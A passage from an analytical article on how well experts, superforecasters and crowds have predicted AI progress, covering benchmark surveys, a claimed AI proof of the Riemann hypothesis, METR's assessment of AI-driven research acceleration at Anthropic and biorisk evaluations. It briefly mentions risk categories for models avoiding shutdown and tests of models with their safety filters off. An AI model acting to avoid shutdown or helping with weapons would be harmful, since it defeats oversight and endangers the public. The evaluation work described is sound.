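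Extrapolating also takes some judgement. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year. Adding another 30 points each year gives 80% and then an impossible 110%. Extrapolating the odds instead keeps the forecast below 100%. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four, so the next two years' odds are 4:1 and 16:1, or 80% and 94%. A forecaster must also choose how many past years to use, so a trend line that fits well in hindsight is weak evidence unless somebody chose the method beforehand.

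Skilled forecasters often start from a trend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the LEAP panel, explains how he forecast driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips. The share was about 0.27% at the end of 2024. After considering the service's growth rate, regulation and manufacturing, Mayland predicted that the share would roughly double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median LEAP expert expected 7.3% in 2027. The 2027 result will partly test whether experts were right to expect growth well above the trend.

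### LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems

Trend lines are of little help in forecasting one-off discoveries. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panellists for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one. The panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers, but Mayland's were quite different.

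| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

AI reached this milestone much sooner than the panel's median forecasts suggested. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The 17-million-line proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

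The forecasting question has nevertheless not resolved. Under the terms in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, "Yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially, found a solution. Without such reports, the answer is "No". For an assisted solution, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

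These terms don't mention the prize, so a clear statement from the institute that it accepts the proof might be enough. Its president, Martin Bridson, has called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That is praise for the announcement, and the institute has yet to decide whether to award the prize. "The conversations are ongoing," Bridson said in remarks that appear in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

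If the organisers wait for the prize, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "No". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* explains that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if the release on 20 November counted as publication, the two years would run until November 2028. The 2030 question could still resolve "Yes" if a suitable journal publishes the proof by the end of 2028 and the institute acts promptly. The institute took more than seven years after publication to award its only prize so far. Its *Millennium Prize Rules* keep its deliberations confidential, which makes the timing harder to forecast.

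Mayland gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 because in 2025 he had noticed the two-year rule. If the 2027 question resolves "No", his careful reading will give him a slightly better score than the median expert, since he gave that answer 98% and the expert gave it 90%. If an early statement from the institute resolves it "Yes", the expert will have given the correct answer five times the probability Mayland did. If the 2030 question resolves "Yes", Mayland will have given the correct answer twice the probability the expert did. The ranking on the first deadline may therefore depend on how an institute words a statement, and hardly at all on who better understood what AI could do.

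The panel's 10% for 2027 therefore reflects more than its view of AI's mathematical ability. According to LEAP, many panellists with low forecasts pointed to the two-year rule, so their forecasts may still score well. Others argued that current language models could not make the deep conceptual breakthroughs these problems require, or that winning Olympiad medals was too different from research, and those arguments have failed regardless of how the question resolves.

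The panellists also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Panellists with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate promotion. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast. One expert instead cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Another company was the first to solve one, but Hassabis's timing was only a few months out. His inside knowledge mattered more than his commercial motive on this occasion.

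Other forecasters expected the result to take longer too. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), stood at 38% in November 2025, with 230 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. It had only 17 forecasters, and its stricter terms require the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude towards the approach that worked, so his proof may not qualify. Individual judgement was no more reliable. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October 2026 that people and AI might together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

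Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarked that forecasters were still predicting 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis a week before the proof. A median of 2035 leaves half the probability for earlier years, or between 5% and 6% a year if spread evenly over nine years. The proof is therefore evidence against the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecasters had ruled out an earlier date.

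### How many questions a ranking needs

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that they show who forecasts AI best. Suppose we compare two forecasters by the difference between their Brier scores on each question. If those differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual rule, a true average gap of $d$ stands out from luck when it is at least two standard errors, which requires

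$$n \ge \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s = 0.15$ and $d = 0.02$, this gives $(0.30/0.02)^2 = 225$ questions. Because the penalty is the square of the error, a gap of 0.02 is what we would expect between a forecaster who knows the right probability every time and one who is always about 14 percentage points off. Even with 225 questions, the observed gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Detecting a true gap of 0.02 four times out of five would take about 440 questions.

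| Independent questions | Smallest average gap that stands out |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150 |
| 38 | 0.049 |
| 64 | 0.038 |
| 225 | 0.020 |

Simulations give similar results. In Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time over 100 independent questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses. That can be enough to pick out exceptional forecasters from a large field, but two good forecasters are harder to tell apart because they are much closer in skill.

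AI questions make the problem worse because one strong model can settle many of them at once. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.05, then 225 questions carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 20. Score gaps smaller than 0.067 therefore can't be distinguished from noise, however many benchmarks the organisers add.

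The sceptics' argument is strongest against claims that a particular person or group, such as superforecasters, has proved better at forecasting AI. It is much weaker against the case for averaging, because the mean forecast's advantage over the typical member follows from arithmetic and needs no track record. The record is also too thin for a few early successes to justify departing from the crowd.

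*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Repeating the tournaments would help more than adding questions to each one. Suppose score differences on questions in the same round have a correlation of 0.05, and the rounds are independent. Collecting the equivalent of 225 independent questions would then take five and a half years at 20 questions a quarter, and still three and a half years at 100 a quarter.

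## Forecasts of AI research milestones

The AI 2025 survey was one such round, in which every question had the same deadline. The form was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and respondents could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Of the 421 respondents, between 317 and 380 answered each numerical question. Some well-known researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, shared their answers, and some of their followers may then have taken the survey.

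### Benchmark scores

In five questions, forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. RE-Bench covers machine learning research, and OSWorld covers everyday computer use. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems from Python projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* included the same questions, but only three to five forecasters answered each one. The table includes the survey's medians at one point in time.

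| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Survey median | Metaculus median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 62.3% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 14% | 40.7% |

The survey's respondents did much better than someone predicting no change. Their median forecast of the gain ranged from 57% of the actual gain on Cybench to 127% on SWE-bench Verified. It was too low on four benchmarks, though only barely on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Earlier forecasters also underestimated benchmark scores, but the respondents' errors were fairly small, perhaps because they expected unusually fast progress. The handful of Metaculus forecasters came closer on SWE-bench Verified, did about as well on Cybench and were further off on the other three.

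An outdated starting point explains part of the miss on Cybench. The form gave 35% as the best score so far, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Adding the median forecast's 27-point gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Epoch AI found another reason in the respondents' written comments: many thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these could bring more scrutiny.

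On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents made the opposite mistake. OpenAI had reported a score of 71.7% for its new o3 model, and several argued that scores rise quickly from that level. But o3 had five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only first attempts. The best score under the survey's rules in December 2024 was 62%, so anyone who extrapolated from o3's score started about ten points too high.

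The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. A few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores, apparently without checking what scores were possible.

### The effect of o3's announcement

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. The company reported that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best score was 2%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 submitted their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

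According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. These errors offset each other, so the combined median of 40% was within a point of the result. A different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a worse forecast, so the combined median's accuracy is weak evidence that the crowd understood the benchmark.

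The late respondents relied on a score that OpenAI had measured itself, but Epoch AI's tests settled the question, and o3 scored closer to 19% on them. An expert made the same mistake. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey predicted in May 2025 that the year's best score would clearly exceed 50%, and he now thinks he read too much into o3's release.

### Interval coverage

The table shows how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the answer on each numerical question.

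| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 77% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 58% |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73% |

Coverage on a single question can't show whether people are calibrated, because everyone is forecasting the same outcome. Taken at face value, the 87% coverage on RE-Bench means people gave slightly wider ranges than they needed, and the 70% on Cybench means too many were confident of a score below 82%.

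Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 intervals contained the answer, or 81%. That is almost exactly the share expected from well-calibrated forecasts, although one year's scores on five related tests are a small sample. The OSWorld figure may also be slightly too high, because the organisers raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis. With revenue and public concern included, the share falls to 77%.

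### Risk levels and revenue

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. They gave a median probability of 65% that OpenAI would report a model at "Medium" or above for model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to improve itself or avoid being shut down. OpenAI's o3-mini reached that level within months. The median for hacking ability was 60%, and OpenAI's Deep Research system soon reached "Medium" in that category.

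These two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.16. Adding the CBRN question, where the median was 30% and the event happened, raises the average to 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to establish much, but there is no sign in them that the crowd's skill at predicting benchmark scores carried over to predicting what a company would declare about its models.

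The largest error was on revenue. Respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The form had again given an outdated starting value, $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so their forecasts would have been far too low even with the correct starting value, since tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Their forecast on public opinion was too high. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

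### Named forecasters against the field

Five well-known people finished near the top of the leaderboard. Cotra came 3rd and Wildeford 14th. Three members of the AI Futures Project also took part under their own names. Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

Cotra reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was hardly better than the median. She came third because her errors across the whole set of questions were smaller than most other participants' errors. Her ranking is more impressive because she submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement.

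Kokotajlo also forecast before o3 was announced, and he ranked 8th among the 138 people who did. Of the 40 people who finished ahead of him overall, 33 had seen the announcement. About 12% of the later respondents beat him, compared with 5% of the earlier ones, which shows that the rankings depended on when people answered.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's staff gained most on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Vollmer lost most on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo lost most on RE-Bench, because they expected too much progress. The three are colleagues with similar views about AI, so their results are not fully independent evidence. Their colleague Eli Lifland kept his own forecasts anonymous because he chose the scoring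 method and decided how the questions resolved.

Epoch AI's analysis doesn't rank the median forecast. In the 508-person contest and the 2022 tournament, the crowd's combined forecast beat about 84% of individuals. If the same was true here, the median would have come about 66th out of 413, behind all five of these people.

That would still be weak evidence that any one of them will beat the median next time. Somebody has to finish in the top 20 even if everyone is equally skilled, and luck counts for a lot with about ten questions, several of which depended on the same models. Third place among 413 corresponds to a score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If skill accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, we should expect the same person to score only 0.25 standard deviations above average on a repeat of the survey, which would put them around 165th.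 If skill accounts for half, we should expect them to come around 44th.

Four of these five people finished in the top 16, which is harder to attribute to luck, though how much harder depends on how many entrants had similar reputations. If reputation were unrelated to skill, four or more such entrants would reach the top 16 less than 1% of the time if there were 20 of them, and about 11% of the time if there were 50. People with a record in AI forecasting may therefore do better than the typical respondent, but a reader picking one of them in advance would have had little basis for choosing Cotra over Kokotajlo.

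### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Cotra published her own forecasts for the year at about the same time.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Value when she forecast | Cotra's median | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | |
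| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one number. It had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra's forecast of 169 is almost exactly on that trend and will be too low if progress has sped up. She describes her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting value. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion.

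She also listed tasks that she was about 80% sure AI still wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI's AI produced in September very probably makes that forecast wrong. She expected about one in five of these forecasts to be wrong, so this miss isn't evidence of poor calibration.

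LEAP's panellists made a larger error on a programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

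However, a reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. But the question asked for the best score by any model, and if ten models of that ability took the test independently, at least one would get five or more about 39% of the time. GPT-5.2's long-run rate was probably much higher than 14%, but the experts should still have allowed for luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the model's ability.

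The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also looked low almost immediately. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year, from a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before forecasting closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for an eight-hour horizon |
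|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Mythos had passed the public's forecast with more than seven months of the year left, and the experts' forecast was only about 10% above Mythos's result. The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, about three years before the end of the experts' median year. The superforecasters' answers imply almost the same pace, but their median date is much closer to the date that pace implies. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, and the two medians may come from different people. The simpler explanation is that many panellists didn't check their two answers against each other.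 Readers can look for this mistake without special knowledge.

### A threefold acceleration

Benchmarks can measure whether AI has become better at research tasks, but not whether research is going faster as a result. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about this directly. The experts had experience in either technical AI research or forecasting AI progress, and one had a doctorate in computer science.

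The question concerned effective compute, which combines gains from more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration. For example, if effective compute had grown ninefold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 729-fold a year for two years.

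The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then forecast again on the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how capable AI would become rather than what would follow. Assuming scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks had no similar effect, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The groups remained far apart on the consequences for society. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18% for every extreme event in the survey, such as global energy use doubling within a year.

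METR describes these results as only suggestive, since the samples were tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first detailed evidence on the subject came from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

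The published estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. A 1.4-fold speed-up from Cotra's starting point would bring the public index to about 176 by the end of 2026, instead of her 169.

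METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help others go faster.

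The measures behind "about twice" and the pilot's "threefold" differ in several respects, so treating the first as two thirds of the second would be a mistake.

| | Pilot question | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Effective compute | Index of benchmark scores |
| Whose progress | AI in general | Anthropic's |
| Compared with | 2018 to the start of 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
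| Speed-up | At least three times | About twice |
| Duration | Two years | About one year |

The comparison period matters most. If progress in 2024 and 2025 was as fast as in the previous six years, doubling that pace would leave Anthropic well short of a threefold acceleration. If progress was already 1.5 times as fast, doubling it would be a threefold acceleration over the older period, though it would still have to last for a second year. Estimates of whether progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 depend partly on the choice of trend line. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares a single straight line with several alternatives, including separate lines for models that reason step by step and models that don't.

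The assessment should still raise the pilot's forecasts. Suppose a doubling by late 2026 is four times as likely if a threefold acceleration is coming by 2029 as it is otherwise. The experts' forecast then rises from 20% to 50%, and the superforecasters' from 8% to about 26%. The ratio of four is only an illustration, but any reasonable ratio leaves some of the original disagreement.

Outside specialists had expected less acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. This was partly because they could see only released models. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times in its report on Haiku 5.5, and the figure rose to 1.9 when METR added newer models that the company had not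 released. On this question, access to unpublished data helped more than expertise or a large crowd did.

### Faster researchers and automated research

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of the progress before, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

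Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and output is proportional to the square root of each:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest improvements are used up sooner when research moves quickly. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a similar figure, saying they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, since people put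 little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company.

If the model is roughly right, AI could make researchers ten times faster while only doubling the pace of AI progress. Two forecasters could then appear to disagree by a factor of five and both be correct, so a question about research acceleration has to specify whether it is about researchers' speed or the pace of progress.

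Neither statement implies that AI has automated research. In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of the year. By her definition, this would be true if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. As of October, Anthropic's staff were still telling METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The milestone therefore looks unlikely to arrive by the deadline. Cotra expected that outcome, but it would be only weak evidence for a 2% forecast over her 10%, with a likelihood ratio of 98 to 90.

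### Forecasts of Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's own threshold is less demanding than Cotra's, because expecting AI to double the rate of progress is enough to meet it. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR partly disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

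Anthropic's position then changed quickly. At the start of November, it said in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the documents to say that it had met the threshold, citing expected progress and overall acceleration rather than what its current models could do.

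Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) opened in July 2025, when Anthropic still had two separate levels for AI research. The forecast was 14 August 2027 for Level 4, the work of an entry-level researcher, and 22 February 2028 for Level 5, a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's announcement came nine months before the first date and fifteen months before the second. But only two people had forecast, so the error is no evidence of how well a larger group would have done.

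The announcement may not resolve the question either. The question requires Anthropic to report that an AI system has reached one of two levels, but the company has replaced both with a single threshold. The announcement was also about the company as a whole and named no model.

The forecasting company FutureSearch had the same difficulty with a newer question, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, which has a deadline of 21 May 2027. "Yes" requires Anthropic to state formally that a model has crossed one of its next-level thresholds, or to activate the corresponding safeguards. FutureSearch decided that the November announcement didn't qualify, and gave a 78% probability that something else would by the deadline.

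Most of that probability comes from Anthropic's schedule. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by about February 2027, and it plans to have comprehensive monitoring of its internal development in place by January. The main reasons for doubt are that a newly listed company may word its statements cautiously and could describe new safeguards as ordinary policy updates. Even a forecaster who is certain that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research could reasonably give this question less than 80%.

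## Forecasts of CBRN milestones

Many forecasting questions about CBRN weapons also depend on what a company declares about its models. In biology, other evidence comes from a written test that compared language models with teams of virologists, and from observing novices work in a laboratory with and without the models. Forecasters underestimated the test scores and the chance of a declaration, but greatly overestimated how much the models would help the novices.

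| What people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates a model High for CBRN by the end of 2025 | 30% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Novices with language models who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

### OpenAI's "High" rating

ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, was the first product that OpenAI rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, calls the rating a precaution. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three weeks later, OpenAI gave the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating, also as a precaution.

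OpenAI made the decision without a jump in test scores. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than OpenAI's earlier models. It corrected flawed laboratory protocols better than they had, but still scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could take a model across it. The company also asked seven specialists to try a version of the model that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would help graduate students and experienced researchers most, and warned that its mistakes could set back even a user with some experience by months.

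Epoch AI rejected the survey respondents' doubts about help for non-experts because it thought a later model, GPT-5.2, had met the threshold. OpenAI's statements from July and August support the weaker conclusion that the company could no longer rule out such help.

A respondent with those doubts could still have sensibly forecast about 30%. Suppose they gave a 10% chance that a model would have the capability by the end of 2025. If one did, OpenAI would declare it 90% of the time, and if none did, it would declare High anyway 25% of the time, out of caution. The chance of a declaration is then

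$$0.10\times 0.90+0.90\times 0.25\approx 32\%$$

After a declaration, the chance that the capability is real rises from 10% to 0.09/0.315, or about 29%. The respondent should become less sceptical, but would still have good reason to think the capability probably isn't there.

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN question would resolve as ambiguous, and so go unscored, because OpenAI had narrowed the category. They later resolved it "Yes". That decision is defensible, since both versions of High describe a model that helps people with basic training make a known weapon. Including the question raised the average Brier score of the crowd's forecasts about OpenAI's risk levels from 0.14 to 0.26.

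### Platform forecasts after the declarations

Metaculus opened its version of the question on 4 December 2024. When the forecast stood at 40%, the middle half of the nine answers ran from 25% to 65%. *AI and Biological Risk* (Ånestrand, 2025) recorded a forecast of 65%, and an undated reading on Metaculus shows 10%. If the answer is "Yes", the forecasts of 40%, 65% and 10% have Brier scores of 0.36, 0.12 and 0.81, so the crowd's apparent skill depends heavily on the date of the forecast being scored.

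Ånestrand, who writes a newsletter on AI forecasting, published his post after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI had already treated two products as High by then, so anyone sure that this counted would have forecast close to 100%. Much of the remaining 35% probably reflected doubt about whether a precautionary rating under a new framework would satisfy the old wording. Metaculus resolved a sister question about hacking "Yes", but no resolution is reported with either the 40% or the 10% reading of the CBRN question. The survey's "Yes" therefore isn't enough to score the Metaculus forecasters.

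A question about Anthropic had the same problem. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, one of its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for safeguards, for Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic describing this as "precautionary and provisional". The prediction market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* would resolve yes only if the company said so clearly and "without hedging". Ånestrand recorded a forecast of 37% for this question months after the safeguards were in place. Anyone who read that as the chance that Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 would have been badly misled.

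### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this only after 2030.

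OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare o3 with the virologists, and found that it already matched a top team. The median forecast date was therefore at least five years too late. The experts were well qualified, since 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The generalists made the same mistake, so combining the two groups' forecasts couldn't have corrected it.

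Testing the models of the time might have helped forecasters more than knowing virology. In its July 2025 evaluation, OpenAI found that even GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, beat the average human score of 40% on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. A forecaster who had tried existing models on such questions would have had good reason to pick an earlier date. The experts knew how hard the questions were for people, but the forecast depended as much on how quickly models were improving at answering them.

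Experts in the study also forecast the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It then fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

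### Active Site's laboratory trial

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, measured it in a laboratory between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety filters off. Earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer.

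Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that represented stages in building a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 77 people before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

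| Forecasters | Number | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
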